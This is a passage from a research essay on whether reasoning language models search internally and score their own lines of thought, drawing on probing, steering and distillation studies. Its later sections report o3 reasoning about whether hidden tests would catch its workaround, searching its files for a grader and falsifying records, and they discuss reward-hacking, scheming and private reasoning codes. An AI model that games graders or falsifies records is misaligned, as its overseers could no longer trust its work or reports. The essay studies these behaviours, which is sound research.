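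Playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. The researchers stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model hadn't learned to finish quickly from its training trees. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions. The model has clearly learned the form of the procedure, but a tree with the right shape can still contain bad scores or end in a move that doesn't follow from them.

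The model learned to imitate both the search and Stockfish's evaluations. Its original training taught it to predict those evaluations, and fine-tuning taught it a procedure for comparing them, using examples that also contained Stockfish's scores. None of the scores in this trace came from the model winning or losing games.

If the written scores determine the move, this model comes close to being a mesa-optimizer, since no programmed loop runs its search. But it is much less worrying than most such cases, because the designers chose the objective by choosing Stockfish as the teacher, and anyone can read the scores in the text. The model's scores can still be wrong about who is winning, either because Stockfish's scores were wrong or because the model copied them badly.

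### Whether the written scores decide the answer

The most direct test would be to edit a score while the model is writing. In the chess example, a researcher could lower the score for the capture on g6 and let the model continue. The model should then pick another move if it relies on what it has written, but still play the capture if it found that move some other way.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes and A* traces in Searchformer's format. For one group of models, they shuffled the traces so that each maze kept its own correct solution but came with the trace from a different maze. The scores in a shuffled trace therefore had no bearing on the maze it came with.

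The shuffled traces worked as well as the correct ones. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained on solutions alone found a path 10.0% of the time. Correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and shuffled traces to 83.3%. On a different, cave-like type of maze, the model trained on shuffled traces found a path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct answer.

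So a model can benefit greatly from writing out a search without using the search's content. The most likely explanation is that each extra token gives the network another pass in which to compute, as when a model writes strings of dots in place of readable reasoning.

The two models may have learned different methods, so the one trained on correct traces may still use its scores. When it solved a maze of its own type, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, as one would expect if it were using the trace. Mixing a few shuffled traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of shuffled traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

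Training the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarding correct solutions didn't restore the link between trace and answer. For the model first trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results also weaken the chess evidence a little. A bigger tree contains more tokens as well as more comparisons, so the rise in playing strength doesn't by itself show that the model uses the scores. The switch to the capture on g6 looks more like real search, since the model's first ranking favoured another move, but it's a single example.

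### From board games to mathematics

If training on written search teaches a general way of searching, it should help with unrelated problems. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained networks similar to MuZero on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They turned the networks' searches into short explanations that follow the chosen move, up to one alternative and sometimes an opponent's reply. They checked every line of play by replaying it in the game. A fifth of the training examples were simpler questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

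Their main training method is self-distillation. The language model answers a question without seeing the explanation. A frozen teacher model reads the same answer with the explanation and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the language model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In a control that used the same training method, the moves and explanations came from a rule-based bot that doesn't search. In another comparison, the model was trained to reproduce the search explanations directly.

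| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Wins in unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Direct imitation of the search explanations | 30.3 | 20% |
| Self-distillation from the rule-following bot | 33.9 | 35% |
| Self-distillation from search | 36.6 | 45% |

Training on board games raised the mathematics score from 24.1 to 36.6, but the bot without search accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained, which leaves 2.7 for search. The training method mattered more than the choice of teacher, since self-distillation beat direct imitation of the same search data by 6.3 points.

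The results for other models support the same conclusion. In mathematics, search beat the rule-following bot by 0.4 points on the larger Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off and by 0.1 points with it on. On Llama-3.1-8B, search was 0.1 points worse than the bot and slightly worse than no training.

An objective seems unlikely to have transferred, because the search scores estimate who will win a game of Connect Four, and an algebra problem has no opponent to beat. A search procedure may have transferred, but the controls suggest it contributed little to the gain in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so most of the gain more likely came from learning general habits that a rule-following bot's examples can also teach, such as working through a problem and giving the answer in the required form.

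The game results are better evidence that the model learned a procedure. Search gave more wins than the bot in three of the four model settings and tied in the fourth. Molfetta and colleagues also found that their trained model tended to win when its moves matched those a fresh search preferred. They take this as a sign that it learned to rank moves by their consequences. But good moves win games regardless of how a player finds them, so this agreement doesn't show how the model chose its moves.

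### When a second attempt helps

Reasoning models often make several attempts within one trace, so each attempt can draw on earlier failures. In parallel sampling, the model instead makes many independent attempts. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out when drawing on earlier failures should work better than parallel sampling.

They treat a solution as a path of *n* steps with at most *W* options at each. After a failed attempt, the model reflects, which here means that it marks one step as the mistake. If *h* is the solution so far and *a* a possible next step, the model's score for that step becomes

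$$\ell(a\mid h) = \ell_0(a\mid h) - \eta\,n(h,a)$$

where ℓ₀ is its original score (the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant), *n(h,a)* is the number of times it has marked the step as wrong, and *η* is the strength of each correction. Every mark divides the step's relative probability by the same factor.

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps with five options each, only one path is right, and the model picks the right option 80% of the time at each step. If its attempts are independent, about one in 70,000 succeeds. If instead the model always identifies the first wrong step after a failure and never takes it again, it can fail at most 200 times, because only 200 wrong steps branch off the correct path, four at each of 50 points.

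Wolf and colleagues prove a more forgiving version of this. Reflection only has to find the first mistake with some probability *p_r*, after the model has made that mistake *m_r* times. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is then at most

$$nW\left(m_r + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\right) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}$$

where *γ* is the lowest probability that the model gives to continuing correctly from any point on a correct path. This grows in proportion to the length of the solution, whereas the number of independent attempts grows exponentially.

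The advantage disappears if the model detects mistakes only late. When reflection finds errors only in the second half of a 50-step solution, and every wrong path keeps branching, the chance of choosing the right first step does not change for more than 33 million attempts. Praising steps that seem right can also do harm, because it makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong step that seemed right.

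The theory also assumes that the model never resumes from a point it has already marked as wrong. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) called it an open question whether language models could drop a line of reasoning early and return to any earlier point. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models get stuck in loops, going back to steps they have already rejected, and that these loops account for many of their failures.

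According to the same theory, a model can learn to search efficiently by imitating searches that are already efficient. Ordinary next-token training on these searches is enough, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with *n* and *W*. However, the imitation has to be very accurate for the proof to hold. For a model to succeed with 90% probability on 90% of problems, when the original search needs up to 200 attempts, the proof requires an average prediction loss of about a millionth per step. This is a sufficient condition, so a real model might succeed with less accuracy.

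Imitating a search can't make a model more efficient than that search. For reinforcement learning, Wolf and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the model learns to add one more attempt to those it has already made. If reflection is right with probability *p_r* greater than one half, the best way to use it is to mark down steps by the same rule, with *η* = log(*p_r*/(1 − *p_r*)). At 80% reliability, each mark against a step divides its odds by four. Like the formulas for search and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this rule reweights a prior by evidence.

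The evidence from real models is more limited. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could often find the first error that the researchers had planted in a simple calculation. The researchers also interrupted reasoning traces from a small distilled version of R1 at regular points and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. In successful traces, the chance of reaching it usually rose in stages, but it had to end up high because the researchers had selected traces that succeeded. The effect of self-corrections is more informative. Most barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

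*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared models trained to backtrack with models that make parallel attempts, using Countdown and Sudoku. Which approach did better depended on the task, the size of the model and the training. Models that learned from detailed search records could become limited to the search strategy in those records, and they wrote more than they needed to. Further reinforcement learning helped the backtracking models find new and much more efficient strategies.

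## What scores the steps inside a reasoning model

When a model backtracks, something in it must determine which line of thought to drop. AlphaZero uses its value head's scores for this. A reasoning model trained with GRPO has no value network, so any such score must be somewhere among the activations that also produce its text.

Scoring an unfinished line of thought is harder than scoring a finished answer. A student may be able to check a completed sum but not tell, halfway through a proof, whether the approach will work. AlphaZero's value head does the harder kind of scoring, since it scores positions long before the game ends.

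### Reading correctness from activations

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six reasoning models. Five were smaller models trained to imitate R1's responses, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another language model to mark the intermediate answer in each part as right or wrong. They trained the probes to predict that mark from the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the part.

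Most intermediate answers were right, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting "right". A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the Llama-8B model trained to imitate R1, the AUC was 0.84 on competition maths, 0.82 on grade-school maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe's probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points on the competition problems.

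A probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model reached it. The probe was 65% accurate when the model was 10% of the way through a part of the trace, compared with 79% at its peak. A probe on an ordinary Llama model without long reasoning did much worse.

The models don't seem to make full use of this information. Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama-based model's reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer more than an 85% chance of being right. This reduced token use by 24%, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

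Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a value function. They trained probes to estimate the chance that a model will eventually answer correctly from a given point *s* in its response:

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)$$

Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations were enough to estimate the chance of success, and the researchers call these numbers value neurons. Other neurons, which they call dopamine neurons, track how much a new paragraph changes the estimate. If a paragraph raises the estimate from 30% to 60%, the change is +0.3, and a logical slip makes the change negative.

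Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Removing random neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6%. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where the researchers also tested it.

This is weaker evidence of an evaluator than it looks. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%, but a model that had lost only its ability to judge which steps were promising should still solve many problems using its learned policy, as AlphaZero plays decent chess from its raw policy alone. General damage to the network could also hurt long reasoning more than a short factual answer, because errors build up over hundreds of tokens. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some value neurons may simply be neurons with unusually large activations.

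### Checking a finished answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest case of a model using an internal check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown with R1-Zero's method. The trained model writes very regular traces. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tries one combination after another, marks each failure as "not 28", and stops at 40 × 14 / 20 with the words "this works".

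The researchers found 33 attention heads that attend to the target number in the prompt when the model reaches a correct result. Disabling three of them, out of 576 in the network, made the model label its own correct solutions as wrong and continue generating attempts in nearly all of 300 test problems. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction could make the model state that it had found a solution when it hadn't.

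This model generates candidates, compares each with a target and stops when one matches, which is a simple search in the sense used for AlphaZero. But the target comes from the prompt, so when the next problem has a different target number, the same heads compare results with that number instead. This fits the possibility Rohin Shah raised of a general search with no lasting objective of its own.

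The check is also unusually easy because the prompt contains the number to match. A model proving a theorem has no such target in its prompt. Results were less clear-cut in a 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model trained to imitate R1. Even with 351 heads disabled, it usually marked the correct solution as wrong and then corrected itself.

### Judging an unfinished line of thought

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, tested the harder judgement. They trained a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, on written searches for a version of Countdown with six numbers and an explicit command for going back. At each step, they computed whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. That isn't easy to see. The paper's own example of a dead end has 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 left and a target of 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) is 425. (The slip is in the illustration,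 and needn't affect the computed labels.)

Probes could decode from the activations both whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. For the final answer, the AUC was above chance early on and rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. Adding the "correct" direction to the activations did not make the model reason better. In the best cases, out of 256 problems, it fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. Directions optimized to make correct answers more likely did no better.

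The interventions changed how long the model's traces were and how often it backtracked, so they were strong enough to affect its behavior. The simplest reading is that the probes found a by-product of the computation, such as how tidy the remaining numbers look, rather than a score used to choose the next step. The network could also use the information in a way that adding a single direction doesn't capture. And the model was trained only to imitate search traces, so a model trained on reward might differ.

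Nwadike and colleagues also criticize the study by Zhang and colleagues for reading only the last layer, where most of the computation is done, and for never testing whether changing the signal changes the reasoning. Using an early exit shows that an outside program can benefit from the signal, but not that the signal affects the model's reasoning.

Backtracking itself is easier to control. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions in models trained to imitate R1 that make them backtrack more or less often. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computed such a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no reasoning training, about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking occurs. Adding the direction to the base model had no effect on backtracking, but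 adding it to the reasoning model built on that base reliably caused backtracking.

The direction seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", perhaps a kind of uncertainty, because it does more than make that word more likely. It doesn't work as a general error signal, because it is active through much of the trace and the model often backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several heuristics that together trigger backtracking.

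### How often models revise their answers

A reasoning model with a reliable internal evaluator should drop wrong answers more readily than right ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives an example where R1 doesn't. R1 is asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. It soon gets the correct answer, 720, but then tries another method and gets 240. It is still comparing the two answers in its thirteenth round of reasoning, and by the twentieth it has a third answer, 480.

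The paper calls this repeated return to the same ideas "rumination" and finds more of it on harder maths problems. R1 often writes that it is confident about a point and then re-examines it. The paper concludes that these remarks don't faithfully track its progress.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured revision more systematically in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and located every point where a trace reached an answer. More than 90% of the reasoning between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Everything after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

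A good evaluator would produce some of this, since a right answer should survive checking. The number of wrong answers that survive is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that further reasoning corrects, on balance, about one in nine of its mistakes. However, the study starts counting at the first complete answer, so it misses any bad approach the model drops earlier.

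Text that the model has already written seems to be part of the problem. *AhaPro* (2026) took picture puzzles on which two recent Qwen models had settled on a wrong answer, and restarted the models with the evidence but without their earlier reasoning. They kept the wrong answer 32 and 39 percentage points less often, though they found the right one only slightly more often. When one of the models made three fresh attempts at each puzzle, it produced 16 correct answers but selected only 10 of them. The samples are small, but they suggest that choosing between candidate answers is a separate weakness from finding them.

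### Truth, expected reward or habit

A score inside a reasoning model could track whether an answer is true, whether it will earn reward, or whether the text resembles previously rewarded text. These nearly always agree in training on maths problems with reliable answer keys, so a probe trained to predict correct answers would work about equally well on a network that tracked any of them.

A problem with a wrong answer key could help distinguish a score for truth from a score for reward or a habit. Suppose the true answer is 12 but the key lists 15, and the model has information about both. A score for truth would favour 12, a score for reward would favour 15, and a habit would favour whichever answer came with familiar signs of success, such as a neat derivation or two methods that agree. None of the probe studies includes such a test.

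How well the probes transfer is some evidence against a single representation of truth that works everywhere. For the Llama-based model, a probe trained on grade-school maths had an AUC of 0.80 on competition maths but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is little better than guessing. This isn't decisive, because even a probe trained on the logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them, and that probe worked well on AIME problems.

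*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupts a model's reasoning, makes it answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. The higher the probability, the more likely the model would have given the same answer if it had finished reasoning. This measure may help determine when to stop, but the probability can be just as high for a wrong answer.

### Vestigial reasoning

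*Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes the strongest case for habit. It argues that reasoning traces contain leftovers of training that no longer do anything, like a whale's hind leg bones. These leftovers persist because training rewards whole responses, including the parts that didn't help.

The essay's main example is a model that plays a loan officer and is rewarded according to a secret rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, perhaps after writing about their income or education. Training reinforces the approval and the irrelevant remarks together. Before long, the network can detect the applicant's nationality and decide in a single forward pass. From then on, mentioning nationality earns no extra reward, so training doesn't push the model to add it to the trace or to drop the remarks about income.

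Andy Arditi, who had run the original loan experiments with colleagues, tested this by making the trained model answer immediately. The model followed the secret rule 99.5% of the time with its usual reasoning. Without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision.

The essay concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That seems premature, because if guessing would give about 50%, the model kept only between half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The format may explain the lost advantage, but the reasoning may also have helped.

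A related result is more convincing. When the secret rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, the model tended to decide correctly when it mentioned income, even before training, and training made it mention income more. When the rule was reversed, a model that mentioned income usually drew the sensible conclusion, which was now wrong, and lost the reward. Training then made it mention income less, even though income still determined the correct decision in every case.

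So a remark such as "that can't be right, let me check" may be a leftover too. But leftovers can't account for all the reasoning on hard problems. A model can apply a simple rule to a loan decision in one forward pass, but it generally can't solve a competition problem that way. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also found that small changes to the activations in the reasoning can flip the final answer of models distilled from R1. One reader of the essay objected that a penalty on length would remove most useless text. The author agreed, but worried that the penalty would also push models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

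### Models that reason about their grader

In some traces, the model writes explicitly about how someone will grade its work. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. They studied versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training.

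Metagaming increased over this stretch in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, though training had included no such tasks. Longer traces don't explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

On an impossible programming task, the model generated reasoning about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another test, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". It also searched its files for a grader, on the assumption that one existed.

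Later alignment training had very uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Questions where a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Record-keeping with pressure to falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The researchers can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model stopped reasoning about the grader or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

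Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that metagaming may be hard to classify as terminal (pursued for its own sake) rather than instrumental (serving some further aim). A model would write about hidden tests if it aimed for a high grade, if it aimed to finish the task and used the tests as a guide to what the user meant, or if it aimed to get through training with some other goal intact. Writing about hidden tests therefore doesn't establish that o3 had learned to pursue reward for its own sake.

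This reasoning is also only loosely linked to the model's actions. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, it reasoned about rewards and oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during training. Some of the talk about graders could be vestigial, although earlier work found that o3's remarks about being tested did affect how often it misbehaved.

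### Demski and Roger on what training does to a trace

Abram Demski argues in *o1 is a bad idea* that this kind of training makes traces less trustworthy. When someone asks an ordinary language model to reason step by step, he says, the text is, in a weak sense, how the model reached its answer, because nobody trained it to prompt itself cleverly. But training for o1 rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. It may improve the reasoning that the words express, or it may teach the model phrases that help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In principle, the model could develop a private language.

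Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, draws a more hopeful lesson in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*. He uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training to protect long-term goals. R1 has a lot of information about how AI systems are trained and thousands of tokens it could use to scheme. Yet its traces from ordinary training tasks show no scheming, even though R1-Zero's training put no pressure on it to look harmless.

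Roger's explanation is that most of a reasoning model's knowledge comes from pretraining on human text. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning can't have added much. Each short stretch of reasoning therefore stays close to what a person might write, and people who work hard on a maths problem are rarely doing it as part of a secret plan. The same weights also produce both the short answers and the long traces, which makes it less likely that a friendly answer comes from a hostile train of thought. R1 probably reached full effort at solving problems within the first few steps of training, and the remaining steps taught it which methods work.

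Because of these arguments, Roger puts the chance that the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold will be schemers at about 15%, down from about 25%. He still considers 15% high.

The studies of activations partly support him. Lee and colleagues found similar checking heads in their base model before any reinforcement learning, and the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found was already in Llama. Training seems to have repurposed existing parts rather than built an evaluator from scratch.

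The o3 results fit Roger's claim less well. One commenter replied that late versions of o3 try to guess the reward at great length and that their traces become less readable as training continues. Roger then limited his claim to ordinary training tasks without prompts that hint at scheming. OpenAI later found that metagaming also rose in engineering tasks, which makes those settings less different. But a model can metagame without scheming, because it can think about its grade without having any goal that outlasts the task.

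Demski and Roger disagree most directly about whether a model's reasoning depends on the meaning of the words in its trace. Roger suggests testing this by having someone rewrite the trace in plain language, as well as they can, about every 1,000 reasoning steps, and training the model to continue from the rewritten version. If performance stays high, the model can't depend much on a private code. Roger gives this an 80% chance of holding for all current models and a 50% chance for the first system that speeds up safety research tenfold. So he takes Demski's worry seriously for future systems, even if he doubts that it applies to R1.

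### What it would take to swap the evaluator

If a programmer replaced AlphaZero's value network with one that valued captured pieces instead of wins, the program would search many moves ahead for ways to capture pieces. That would show that the value network determines the goal and the search finds moves that achieve it.

For a reasoning model, the matching experiment would replace whatever scores its lines of thought with something that scores them for a different aim, leaving the prompt and the rest of the network unchanged. The model would then have to pursue the new aim competently. Stopping earlier, backtracking more or getting more answers wrong wouldn't be enough, because damage to the network can cause all of these.

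A good first test would be to change the input to the three checking heads in Lee and colleagues' Countdown model, so that they receive 30 when the prompt says 28. If the model then accepted combinations that make 30, the check would work as a replaceable target. If it also began to propose combinations that come closer to 30, the target would be guiding the search as well as ending it. Lee and colleagues switched the heads off and pushed the model towards accepting or rejecting an answer, but they didn't give it a new target. Nobody appears to have done this in a general reasoning model either. Researchers would first have to find a score that controls the reasoning there.

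The nearest experiment changes a model's beliefs about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that the grader prefers a certain behaviour, and the other implied the opposite. Both copies then did the same task. The more their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is. Models that the researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack became much more sensitive to these beliefs.

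This test can distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the intended task, which ordinary training can't do as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. But the test changes only the information that reaches the evaluator, not the evaluator itself. If a reasoning model ignores its grader's new preferences, it may have no internal objective, or training may have fixed its objective so firmly that new beliefs don't affect it, just as editing the checkmate rule doesn't affect AlphaZero's value head.
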